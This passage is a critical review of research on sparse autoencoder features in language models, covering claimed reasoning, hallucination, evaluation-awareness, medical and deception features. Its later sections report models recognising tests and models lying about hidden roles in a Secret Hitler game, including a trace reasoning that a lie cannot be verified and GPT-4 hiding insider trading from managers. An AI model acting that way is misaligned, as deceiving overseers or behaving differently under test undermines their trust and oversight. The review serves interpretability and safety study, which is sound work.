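A theorem in the paper gives a reason to expect SAEs to pick up a recurring word more easily than the reasoning around it. It describes the activation vector of a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue, such as the token "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The vector g contains everything that differs between ways of writing the same reasoning. It is random, with an expected squared length of 1, and it spreads evenly over k − 1 further directions. The SAE in this model has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of the k directions, and it chooses the activations z that minimise

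‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where the columns of W are the k directions. Since these directions are perpendicular, each coordinate is a separate problem. For a positive coordinate x, the task is to minimise (x − z)² + λz, and setting the derivative to zero gives z = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. The penalty therefore shortens large coordinates by λ/2 and deletes small ones.

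The cue is a single coordinate of size a, so it loses only λ/2. For the varied part, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length that survives is at most

b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2. The cue keeps 0.9 of its size. The table shows what happens to the varied part. Its last column uses the exact expression from the proof, which is well below the bound.

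| Directions that share the varied part | Typical size of a coordinate | u | Bound on the share recovered | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.151 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

The varied part has the same total size in every row, but spreading it over more directions makes each coordinate smaller, while the threshold stays at 0.1. With 900 directions, a coordinate has to be three times its typical size to survive. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K largest activations. The cue survives if it is among the K largest, but the share of the varied part that a fixed K recovers shrinks toward zero as the number of directions grows.

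The mathematics is sound and shows that sparse coding keeps what is stable and drops what is thinly spread. But it assumes that the stable part is a word and the thinly spread part is reasoning. If a language model had one direction that was active whenever it made a deduction, however the deduction was worded, that direction would correspond to v₁ and the SAE would keep it. Whether such a direction exists is the question in dispute. Ma and colleagues rightly describe the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

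### Inserting a few tokens

The first experiment tests the second criterion. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues find the tokens and the two- and three-token sequences on which it is most active in the reasoning texts. They insert a few of these into 500 passages from the Pile and compare the feature's activation on passages with and without the insertion. They use eight insertion methods. Some put three tokens at the start of the passage, scatter them through it or replace random words with them, while others insert short sequences or add the context that usually precedes a token.

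The strongest effect over all eight decides the feature's class:

- token-driven, if d is at least 0.8 and p is below 0.01;
- partially token-driven, if d is from 0.5 to 0.8 and p is below 0.01;
- weakly token-driven, if d is from 0.2 to 0.5 and p is below 0.05;
- context-dependent, if d is below 0.2 or p is 0.05 or more.

For layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the full row of results, split here by reasoning corpus, is as follows:

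| Corpus | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K-1.1 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| General Inquiry | 33 | 8 | 15 | 44 |

Among the main configurations, the s1K-1.1 results support Ma and colleagues' argument least, since 45% of the features respond to inserted tokens. The highest share is 90%, in two layers of Gemma 3 4B.

Chance explains little of these results, even though each is the best of eight attempts. With 500 passages in each group, the d for an ineffective insertion has a standard error of about 0.06, so the threshold of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. Given eight attempts, fewer than one in a hundred ineffective insertions would reach that threshold.

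The weak class is a bigger concern because an effect of 0.2 is far smaller than the difference that got these features selected, so most of a weakly token-driven feature's response could depend on something else. Across the 14 main configurations combined, 44% of the features are token-driven, 12% partially, 18% weakly, and 26% context-dependent. Even without the weak class, words alone have at least a medium effect on more than half of the candidates.

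At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, with s1K-1.1, the features have a mean activation of 416.5 on ordinary text, 549.8 on ordinary text with inserted tokens and 558.3 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues conclude that the inserted tokens bring the activations level with those on real reasoning. But the medians are 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so by that measure insertion closes only about a third of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. The means probably depend on a few features with very large activations.

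The abstract also gives 45% to 90% as the range for 22 configurations, but that range covers only the main 14. Six others cover Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, and the remaining two repeat one Gemma 3 setup with other ranking measures. Over all 22, the range is 43% to 96%, and the lowest mean d is 0.602. The Gemma 2 models partly depart from the general pattern, with one to six token-driven features in each list.

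### Counterexamples written by a language model

A context-dependent feature might represent reasoning, or it might respond to a pattern that the insertions did not reproduce. To distinguish these cases, Ma and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating texts. Gemini proposes an explanation and then writes two kinds of counterexample. False positives are texts without reasoning that should activate the feature. False negatives are paraphrases of strongly activating texts that keep the reasoning but should leave the feature inactive.

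The thresholds depend on the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. If that is 10, a false positive counts only if it activates the feature above 5, and a false negative only if the activation stays below 0.5. Gemini writes five of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping once it has three valid ones of each. It then gives a verdict on the feature.

Ma and colleagues analyzed up to 20 context-dependent features from each main configuration, 248 analyses in all, and Gemini classified none as genuine reasoning features. Eight additional configurations brought the total to 374 analyses, with the same result.

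Some examples are strong evidence that a feature responds to wording rather than reasoning. Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B activates as strongly on a passage that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" as on "First, I need to identify the core mathematical operation". It is inactive on a paraphrase about dividing nine cookies among three friends that omits the opening phrase. The insertion test had classified this feature as context-dependent, probably because no insertion used a sequence of more than three tokens. The test can therefore underestimate how many features respond to fixed wording.

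Other examples are weaker. One false positive for feature 163 explains that hikers crossing a dangerous mountain pass must first follow a steep ridge and then cross a glacier. Ma and colleagues count it as text without reasoning, but many people would call working out the steps to a goal practical reasoning. The paraphrases can have the opposite problem. In one original text for feature 1123, the writer works out how to answer a question about current AI research, but the paraphrase appears to state only that generative AI is advancing rapidly. Because the paraphrase keeps the answer and drops the deliberation, a real reasoning feature should not activate on it.

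These examples matter because Gemini writes the counterexamples, interprets them, and classifies the feature. The activation thresholds independently check whether the feature responded, but nothing comparable checks that the false positives are free of reasoning or that the paraphrases preserve it. Human readers could easily check a random sample for both.

The test also lacks a positive control, a case that ought to pass. Gemini gets up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needs only three successes, so the procedure shows that counterexamples exist but gives little information about how common they are. Almost any detector of a broad concept would have some. A feature for apologies might respond to a sarcastic "well, excuse me" and miss an apology in legal language, and people would still find the label "apology" useful. Ma and colleagues could have run the procedure on features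 with widely accepted labels, or on a classifier built to recognise reasoning in many wordings. Without such a comparison, a result of zero out of 374 could mean that none of the candidates is a reasoning feature, or that no feature of any kind would pass.

### How far the negative result reaches

The overlap between the features selected from the two reasoning corpora is evidence that does not depend on Gemini's judgment. A general reasoning feature should appear in the top 100 for both mathematics problems and general questions. In the Gemma 3 models, between 11 and 32 features appear in both lists, depending on the model and layer. Most candidates are therefore specific to one corpus. They may respond to subject matter, format or phrasing, or the model may use different features to reason about different subjects.

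The candidates match the features in earlier papers less closely. Ma and colleagues used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but they chose their own 100 features by contrasting reasoning traces with general text. They did not set out to test the 46. Their contrast is also cruder than a comparison of two solutions to the same problem, because mathematics problems differ from web pages in many ways besides reasoning.

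Ma and colleagues keep only 64 tokens of each text, which could also affect the features they select. If these are the first 64, the candidates come mostly from the openings of chains of thought, where phrases like "First, I need to" are common and backtracking is rare. A feature for noticing a mistake would then have had little chance of being selected.

A more basic limit, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge, is that reasoning may be spread over many features. If 20 features each responded to deductions in a different style of writing, a paraphrase would switch one off and another on. Each would fail the third criterion, even though together they would track deduction well. The finding is therefore evidence against labelling a single feature "reasoning", but it doesn't settle whether a combination of an SAE's features captures reasoning.

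In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that each basic reasoning behaviour corresponds to one direction in activation space, and they use an SAE's decoder directions to find these behaviours.

The 22 configurations behind the result use fewer than 22 models, all from two families, Gemma and Llama. Eighteen configurations use Gemma models, two use Llama 3.1 8B, and two use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is a Llama model with further training.

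Ma and colleagues also report a small steering experiment on the three top-ranked features at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with feature 1053, to 20.2% with feature 0 and to 33.3% with feature 578. On AIME it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with feature 1053 and to 10.0% with feature 0, and did not change with feature 578. The abstract's summary, that steering "yields minimal changes on the evaluated benchmarks", describes these results poorly. The phrase used in the body of the paper, "minimal changes or degradations", is more accurate.

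GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that the steering damaged the output so much that the model often gave no usable answer. Ma and colleagues tried only one steering strength, twice the maximum activation, which Galichin and colleagues had settled on for a different model. The experiment therefore cannot show whether weaker steering would have helped. The main argument does not rely on this experiment, and Ma and colleagues say that steering is an unreliable guide to whether a feature encodes reasoning.

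### What became of the earlier claims

The published version of Galichin and colleagues' paper does not mention the critique, and its conclusion still claims mechanistic evidence that particular features are causally linked to reasoning. Later papers still rely on the work. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) cites ReasonScore as direct evidence that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms.

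Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, measured ReasonScore's precision, meaning the share of the features it selects that can control a reasoning strategy when steered. Their own method, which chooses features by their effect on the model's next-token scores, had 28% better precision. Its precision was still only 0.61 in the distilled Llama model and 0.52 in Qwen3 8B, so roughly four or five in every ten selected features failed. Because the method looks for features that promote a list of reasoning-related words, the same doubt about wording applies to its successes.

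Some uses of these features would still work even if Ma and colleagues were right about all of them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAE activations from a reasoning model to determine when to add steering vectors to a model with no reasoning training. A feature that responds only to the phrases that accompany backtracking could time the steering well, provided that the phrases come at the right moments.

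### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

All of these studies compare reasoning with some other kind of text. Comparing good reasoning with bad would remove the difference between a chain of thought and a web page. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* and found a new confound.

The researchers took their texts from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and each receives a numerical reward. They treated 1,000 answers with a reward of at least 2.0 as good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from layer 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. The score was 0.005 for all the features.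 It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that separated the groups and projected those onto a two-dimensional map.

Nagilla and colleagues point out that the 0.79 comes from features they had chosen for separating these same texts, and they ran further checks. An ordinary Llama Scope SAE, trained without the rewards, scored only 0.02 even with its 50 most different features. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases separated the groups with an AUC of 0.75 on texts it had not seen. Another classifier reached an AUC of 0.70 using only the answer's length, whether the reasoning section had been closed, and whether there was a final answer in a box.

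The good answers had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for the bad ones. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good group and 69% of the bad. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects solution completeness, meaning whether the model produced a complete, well-formed answer.

The confound is real, but the evidence does not establish "mostly". Given those percentages, the presence of a box alone would yield an AUC of about 0.65. But after Nagilla and colleagues removed digits and words connected with final answers, their text classifier still reached 0.83 in cross-validation, compared with 0.84 on the full text. Other differences in wording must therefore also separate the groups, and these could reflect topic, problem difficulty or even reasoning quality. The 0.70 figure for the three structural facts is also uncertain, with a reported spread of ±0.20, and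 the results come from single runs.

Completeness partly results from reasoning well, since a model that reasons poorly is less likely to reach an answer. Removing all differences in completeness could therefore remove some of the differences in reasoning that the researchers wanted to study. A useful next step would be to compare only responses of similar length that contain a boxed answer, using texts that were not used to select the features. If the features still separated high-reward responses from low-reward ones, completeness could not fully explain the difference.

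## Features that predict wrong answers or recognise a test

Multiple-choice questions avoid some of the difficulties of comparing chains of thought because the answer is a single letter. Right and wrong answers have the same length and format, and researchers can read the model's preference among the letters directly from its output scores. They can test whether a feature's activation predicts a wrong answer, whether changing the feature changes the answer, and whether the change goes in the same direction when the question is laid out differently. A feature can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

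### A claim about the cause of errors

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, look for the features behind hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Their model is Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE of 131,072 features. They first find the layers where the SAE activations for false answers move away from the average for true ones. Within those layers, they score each feature by direct logit attribution (DLA). A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Feature i's contribution to the wrong token's lead over the correct one is

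Cᵢ = fᵢ(x) wᵢ · (u_wrong − u_correct)

where fᵢ(x) and wᵢ are the activation and decoder direction, as before, and the two u's are the vectors that the model uses to compute the logits of the two tokens. If the activation is 5 and the dot product is 0.04, the feature adds 0.2 to the wrong token's lead.

Chen and colleagues train a linear probe to detect hallucinations using the 100 features with the largest scores. Their method cannot establish that these features are "not merely correlated with hallucination, but mechanistically responsible" for it, as they claim. DLA measures only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers, and the method does not include changing a feature during a run to see whether the answer changes.

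Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, ran that experiment on two smaller models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B. They used published Gemma Scope 2 SAEs at two layers of each model and eight datasets, including questions on science, medicine and common misconceptions. Each question appears in three prompt templates and four answer orders. They held out about a fifth of the questions for the final tests.

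The main measure is the logit margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. If these are 5.0 and 5.2, the margin is −0.2 and the model answers wrongly. If the other letters have negligible probability, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 45%. An intervention that raised the margin by 0.3 would correct the answer.

### How well features predict errors

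Nourbakhsh and colleagues rank features by their weights in six linear probes, each with a different target:

- whether the answer is wrong;
- whether the margin is at most 0.5 or at least 2;
- whether the answer is confidently wrong or confidently right;
- whether the answer is wrong, among questions with a margin of at most 0.5;
- the margin itself;
- the entropy of the answer probabilities, which is high when the model spreads them over several letters.

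These targets overlap more than you would expect from their names. The paper calls a margin of 0.5 or less "low", but every wrong answer has a negative margin when the model picks the highest-scoring letter. The "low-margin" group therefore includes highly confident wrong answers, and the fourth probe compares all the wrong answers with the narrowly right ones.

Separate probes, each using up to 1,000 features, measured how well the features predict the targets on the test questions. At the last token of the prompt, the average AUC was between 0.71 and 0.74 for the four yes-or-no targets. The features predicted entropy (how undecided the model is) better than the margin (how far it favours the correct answer), with a median share of variance explained of 0.285 for entropy and 0.117 for the margin. On the question text alone, before the options, the AUC for wrong answers was only 0.57.

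An AUC above 0.7 shows real predictive power, but it is little evidence that the particular features on a list matter. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the HalluSAE method to their models and trained a classifier on the 100 features it selected. Its average AUC was 0.775, compared with 0.761 for classifiers trained on 100 randomly chosen active features. Selecting features by DLA therefore added little predictive power. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that random SAE directions did well on probing tests.

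### Screening for format and content

Features can predict errors because they respond to something about the question's layout or subject. A model may do badly on chemistry, for example, or when the correct answer is D. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore give each feature four artifact scores:

- **Option letter:** how much of the feature's activation depends on which letter is correct, with the question and template held fixed.
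- **Prompt template:** how much depends on the template, with the question and answer order held fixed.
- **Answer order:** how much of the variation remains once the question and template are known, since only the answer order still varies.
- **Text content:** the feature's strongest association with the question's category, length or wording.

A feature's artifact risk is the highest of its four scores, after each is converted to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting. A feature at percentiles 0.30, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.85 has a risk of 0.85, which is above the limit of 0.80, so it fails. A feature at 0.78 on all four passes.

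Nourbakhsh and colleagues note that the score is relative and not a probability of contamination. Because it only ranks features, some would pass even if all of them depended heavily on format, and some would fail even if none did.

A feature must also be active often enough to study, but not almost always, and must predict errors in at least two datasets. Of 81,304 candidates found without using the text of the correct answer, 2,205 met all the conditions. The researchers kept the best 300 and used DLA to reduce these to 55, of which 26 still carried a tag for a possible artifact or a recognisable topic or format.

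### What a failure rate of 95.5% means

The audit found that 95.5% of the features in the adapted HalluSAE classifier fail the artifact criterion, but part of this rate follows from how the criterion is defined. A feature fails if it is in the top fifth on any of four scores. If the scores were independent, an average feature would have a 0.8⁴, or 41%, chance of staying out of the top fifth on all four, so about 59% of features would fail by construction.

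The scores are probably not independent, but the baseline failure rate for the full set must still lie between 20% and 80%. It would be 20% if the same features made up the top fifth on all four scores, and 80% if no feature was in the top fifth on more than one.

Of the 711 features, 679 (95.5%) exceeded the limit in every setting where the classifier used them, 23 in only some, and nine in none. The baseline applies to one setting at a time, so it is better compared with the share of all feature-and-setting combinations above the limit, which is 98.9% (2,987 of 3,020). That is well above even the 80% ceiling, so the HalluSAE features are more closely tied to format or content than the typical feature.

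Part of the excess may come from how often the features are active. The median HalluSAE feature in the intervention tests was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the other features tested at that position. A feature that is almost always zero can hardly correlate with text length or template. Nourbakhsh and colleagues do not report the failure rate of random features that are active equally often, which would be the right control.

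The option-letter score also penalises features that help the model give the correct answer. At the last token of the prompt, the model has to turn its choice into a letter, so a helpful feature would have to respond differently when the correct answer moved from A to C. DLA also favours features that push particular letters. Such a feature could be an important part of how the model answers, but it would be wrong to label it "error" or "hallucination".

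The figure also comes from an adaptation that used different models, fixed layers and answers reduced to letters. It is a good reason to doubt the label on the features that Chen and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B, but it was not measured on those features.

### Changing one feature at a time

For the intervention tests, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used up to ten of the test prompts on which each feature was most active. They set the feature to zero, set it to its mean, and raised it by one, two and four standard deviations. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features that were also active on the test questions. Intervening on any feature disturbs the model, so an effect is evidence for the selection method only if it is larger than the effect of intervening on the random features.

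| Features and position | Interventions | Average size of margin shift | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, question text | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| Random, question text | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
| Selected, answer options | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
| Random, answer options | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |
| Selected, last token | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Random, last token | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
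| HalluSAE, last token | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

On the question and answer text combined, the selected features shifted the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for the random features. The selected features corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, and the random features corrected 0.058%. Both differences are statistically significant. But in more than 41,000 interventions, the selected features turned 35 wrong answers right and 36 right answers wrong, so they influence the answer somewhat but don't tend to improve it.

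The advantage in corrections also depends on how one counts. Each combination of feature and prompt received five interventions, so one easily changed answer can appear several times. The 35 corrections by selected features came from 14 combinations out of 8,256, or 0.17%. The eight corrections by random features came from eight combinations out of 5,709, or 0.14%. These rates, which include prompts that the model already answered correctly, are almost the same, although the selected features may have had stronger effects on a few prompts.

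The larger margin shifts are also partly due to how the researchers edited the model. After they adjusted for edit size and other differences between the tests, the selected features' advantage over random ones remained for the answer options but was no longer clear for the question text or for both together. At the last token, the selected features shifted the margin less than the random ones.

The models' confidence helps explain why so few answers changed. The 1B model was wrong on 56.2% of test prompts, and on 52.0% it gave a wrong letter a probability of at least 70%. More than nine in ten of its errors were therefore confident, and the same is true of the 4B model. When a wrong letter has a probability of at least 70%, the margin is −0.85 or lower, which is more than four times the size of the average shift from a selected feature.

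The HalluSAE features produced much larger shifts, averaging 1.76, but changed the probability of the correct letter by only half a percentage point on average. This can happen when one letter is far ahead. With two letters in contention, moving the margin from −7 to −5.24 raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1% to 0.5%. The HalluSAE features did not correct errors at a detectably higher rate than random features.

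Nourbakhsh and colleagues also compared the direction of each feature's effect across templates and answer orders. A feature that made the model favour wrong answers in general should move the margin the same way in all of them. The selected features were not detectably more consistent than random ones. The paper does not report the rates of agreement themselves, so it is hard to tell how unstable the effects are. The size of the shift rose steadily with steering strength for only 52% of combinations.

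The audit concludes that the features reflect a context-dependent competition between answers rather than a mechanism for errors. That fits the results, but the interventions changed only one feature at a time, so they could have missed an error mechanism that, like reasoning, could be spread over many features. Both models also belong to the Gemma family.

### Features that recognise a test

Format is an even more serious confound in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness matters for safety because tests are misleading if a model behaves better in them than in real use. Tests often look different from ordinary requests, so a feature that responds to exam-style formatting can appear to recognise a test.

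*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 open-weight models. On a standard set of chat transcripts, Gemma 2 9B Instruct distinguished tests from real use with an AUC of 0.676. On a second set, which includes test and deployment prompts in both benchmark and casual formats, its AUC fell to 0.508, about chance. The AUC of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

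The researchers then looked for SAE features in Gemma 3 1B Instruct. They subtracted the model's average activation on deployment prompts from its average on test prompts and used the resulting direction as a probe. The probe's highest AUC across layers was 0.680 on one dataset and 0.745 on the prompts with crossed formats. Its average AUC across layers was slightly below 0.5 on both, so some of the apparent success may be luck in the choice of layer.

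The highest cosine similarity between any feature's direction and the probe was 0.198, so that feature accounts for only about 4% of the probe's squared length (0.198²). A similarity of 0.198 is still above chance, since the best of 16,384 random directions in the model's 1,152-dimensional activation space would typically reach about 0.12. No single feature matches the probe, but 25 perpendicular features with a cosine similarity of 0.2 each could together reproduce it completely.

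The features closest to the test side of the probe decode to digits and capital letters, and those closest to the deployment side decode to fragments of Unicode and various languages. If "decode" has its usual meaning here, these are the tokens that a feature makes more likely in the output. They may not describe the text that activates the feature, as with the "reputation" feature in Gemma 2 9B.

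Average activations on the crossed prompts are better evidence. The table shows the three features with the largest increase from deployment to test prompts. The dataset has two versions of the deployment prompts in each format, so the deployment columns have two values.

| Feature | Benchmark format, test | Benchmark format, deployment | Casual format, test | Casual format, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
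| 547 | 1.6 | 1.0 and 2.7 | 44.6 | 46.6 and 13.8 |
| 134 | 34.9 | 27.7 and 33.3 | 49.3 | 37.1 and 44.1 |
| 15800 | 12.3 | 1.5 and 1.7 | 0.04 | 1.1 and 1.0 |

Feature 547 has the largest overall difference between test and deployment prompts, but it mainly tracks whether the prompt's format is casual. A catalogue that ranked features by mean difference would still put it first under "test". Feature 15800 is the only one that Nayan and colleagues find interpretable, because it decodes to words for "statement" in English, Hindi and Spanish. It responds to tests in benchmark format but hardly activates on casual ones, so "test" would be a poor label for it too.

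Feature 134 is the most promising of the three. In both formats, it is more active on test prompts than on either version of the deployment prompts, though the differences are small compared with its usual activation. Nayan and colleagues do not explain what it responds to, and they treat the whole SAE analysis as exploratory. The feature would be a good candidate for further tests of meaning.

In another experiment, they steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at three layers along a direction that separates test from deployment prompts, without using an SAE. Steering towards "test" lowered the model's AUC for distinguishing the two from 0.676 to 0.552, while a matched random vector barely changed it, at 0.685. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the AUC to 0.601 with the learned vector and to 0.608 with the random one. These two effects differed, because the learned vector made the model call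 fewer prompts tests while the random vector made it call more of them tests. But since the random vector also lowered the AUC, the abstract's claim that random controls do not affect the tasks is too strong.

### Medical features that are silent at the answer

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) starts from features with better-supported labels. It studies triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. The models read 60 patient messages and either choose one of four letters or answer in free text. Gemma 3 4B got 55.0% right with letters and 71.7% in free text. Gemma 3 12B did better with letters, getting 81.7% right compared with 71.7% in free text.

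To see where this difference arises, the researchers followed three medical features at each layer they studied. In the 4B model, they chose the features by comparing medical and non-medical exam questions in English, Spanish and French. Ablating the features lowered accuracy on the medical questions but left the others unaffected. This is more support for a label than many catalogues offer. However, the features are not very sensitive, since at layer 29 they were active in both formats on only 30, 44 and 26 of the 60 patient messages.

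The researchers tested whether a change of answer format affects these features more or less than random ones. They chose random features with a similar average activation, between half that of the weakest medical feature and twice that of the strongest. This matching matters because a feature that is never active is zero in both formats and would look perfectly stable.

The relative change is the difference between a feature's peak activations in the two formats, divided by their average. For example, peaks of 100 and 98 give 2/99, or about 2%. At the late layers used for the main results, the medical features changed by less than 0.5% and the matched random features by 12% to 28%.

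Much of this contrast follows from the design. The patient's message comes before the multiple-choice instructions, and these models process text from left to right, so the instructions cannot change the activations on the message. Nearly all the medical features' peaks lie within the message, while many of the random features peak on the instructions, which the free-text version lacks. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues looked only at the message, both groups of features changed by less than 1%. The matched control therefore shows that the medical features respond more to the clinical text than to the answer format, but it cannot show that the model's judgment of the case is stable.

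This result depends on the layer. At layer 24 of the 12B model, the medical features changed more than the random ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that the features selected there respond to medical words in general, including words in the answer options, such as "doctor". The same selection rule can therefore pick out different kinds of features at different layers.

At the token where the model chooses its letter, all three medical features were inactive in every case and every model. In Gemma 3 4B, a linear probe for emergency cases still had an AUC of about 0.87 at that token, so other features must carry some of the information. The three features' inactivity therefore does not show that the model ignores the medical content when it answers. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUC fell from nearly 1 on the message to about 0.5 at the answer.

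Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried to change the answers by intervening in Gemma 3 4B. They removed three features that respond to the multiple-choice format, and separately steered against the average difference between the formats. At most two of the 60 answers changed, and both remained acceptable. These experiments did not target the medical features. They were also weak; the ablation removed about 0.4% of the activation's length on an average token. The null result is therefore not evidence that the features are irrelevant to the answer.

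### When a near-perfect probe corrects nothing

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between prediction and influence in Qwen 2.5 7B. The model detected only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases among 400 medical messages, yet a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers found 3,695 SAE features associated with hazards after correction for multiple testing. They clamped the top 20 at their average level in correctly detected cases, and then at twice that level. Neither setting corrected any of the 79 missed hazards, and clamping random features also corrected none.

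The experiment is weaker evidence about SAE features than it appears. The researchers trained their SAE on only 62,662 token activations, and an average token activated 1,455 features, which is not very sparse. In every condition, the model also still detected all the hazards it had caught originally. Neither the selected features nor the random ones changed any result, so the comparison cannot distinguish their effects, and the intervention may have been too weak.

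The probe's success is also open to doubt. Doctors invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. Classifying the cases by source alone would give an AUC of about 0.83. Some of the 3,695 features may therefore distinguish doctors' invented cases from patients' real messages.

Basu and colleagues had more success with a steering vector that did not use the SAE. At low strength, it corrected five missed hazards, while a random direction corrected seven. At ten times that strength, it corrected 19 but made the model miss four of the 65 hazards it had previously detected. So the output can respond to changes in the activations, even though clamping these SAE features had no effect.

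Errors can also change with the layout of the question, which makes it harder to find a feature that predicts them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice test with all 23 other assignments of the letters to the four recommendations. The average accuracy of Gemma 3 4B rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its score in free text. Many of its original errors therefore depended on one arrangement of the letters. A feature that predicted those errors could fail under another arrangement because the model no longer made them.

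## Features labelled as deception

Public SAEs for Gemma and Llama come with machine-written labels, so a researcher studying deception can search the catalogue for the word and find features with names like "deception and betrayal". But such a feature may respond only to lies in stories or the news, in which case it would not help detect when a model is lying.

### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features of this kind by getting models to lie. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which a hidden leader has to win an election. The prompt assigns the model the role of Fascist Leader and includes a prewritten transcript of play with four simulated players. In the sixth round, two players ask the model directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist, and one adds that silence will count as an admission. If the model wins the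 presidency, its side wins immediately. The rules forbid lying in speeches but also state that nobody checks and that the new president can pardon offenders.

All 38 models in the study lied about their side at least once. This threshold is easy to meet, since a model that lied in one game out of five would have an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten games. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, too few for DeLeeuw and colleagues to draw error bars, and they lost some records when a hosting service closed. The figure for Grok 3 is especially unclear because an appendix lists it as having the lowest rate of lying, two trials out of ten, but according to a note on the main chart, only two of the ten Grok trials survived.

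The prompt also begins with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, and bluffing is part of the game. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this rules out any claim about models lying spontaneously. It matters less for a test of features, which only needs clear lies. Some models' reasoning traces included a plan to lie. Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace, for example, included the reasoning that it could lie because the system had no way to verify its answer. Gemma 2, the model in the first feature test, produces no such trace, so it is harder to tell a planned lie from confusion about the assigned role. Such confusion was common in the smallest models.

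### Four silent features and one active one

For Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the labels of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, using words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". Four of the features they found were inactive in most examples of lying:

- 14971, "deception and betrayal";
- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech";
- 6442, "deception and manipulation";
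- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts".

Only feature 5665, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

It is not very surprising that the other four features did not activate. The sentence "I am a Liberal" has the same words whether the Fascist Leader says it as a lie or a Liberal says it truthfully, and it contains nothing to activate a feature that responds to tales of betrayal or reports of fake news. The labels could still describe topics accurately, since a label like "misinformation in news contexts" should not be expected to cover a party game.

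Feature 5665 is hard to interpret because the whole game is about secret roles, so a feature for secrecy might be active whether or not the model lies. A control could use the same transcript but make the model a Liberal, so that it gave the same answer truthfully. If the feature were just as active, it would be responding to the setting of the game rather than to lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues report no such comparison, though they list more control conditions as future work.

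They also tested the features on examples from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of insider information from its managers. The deception features did not activate on the selected examples either. But GPT-4 wrote those lies and Gemma only read them, so the result concerns how Gemma processes another model's lie and provides little evidence about what happens inside a model that is lying.

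### Turning the features up and down

The steering tests used Llama 3.3 70B and a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company, that lets users set a feature anywhere from −1 to +1. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried more than 100 hand-picked features with labels about deception, lying, scheming, concealment and identity. They renamed the two sides Snails and Slugs to avoid political associations. The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs, including when the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 and when it was set to +1.

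By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them. DeLeeuw and colleagues take this difference to mean that the SAE may have missed the mechanism behind strategic lying, or that the deception labels may be inaccurate.

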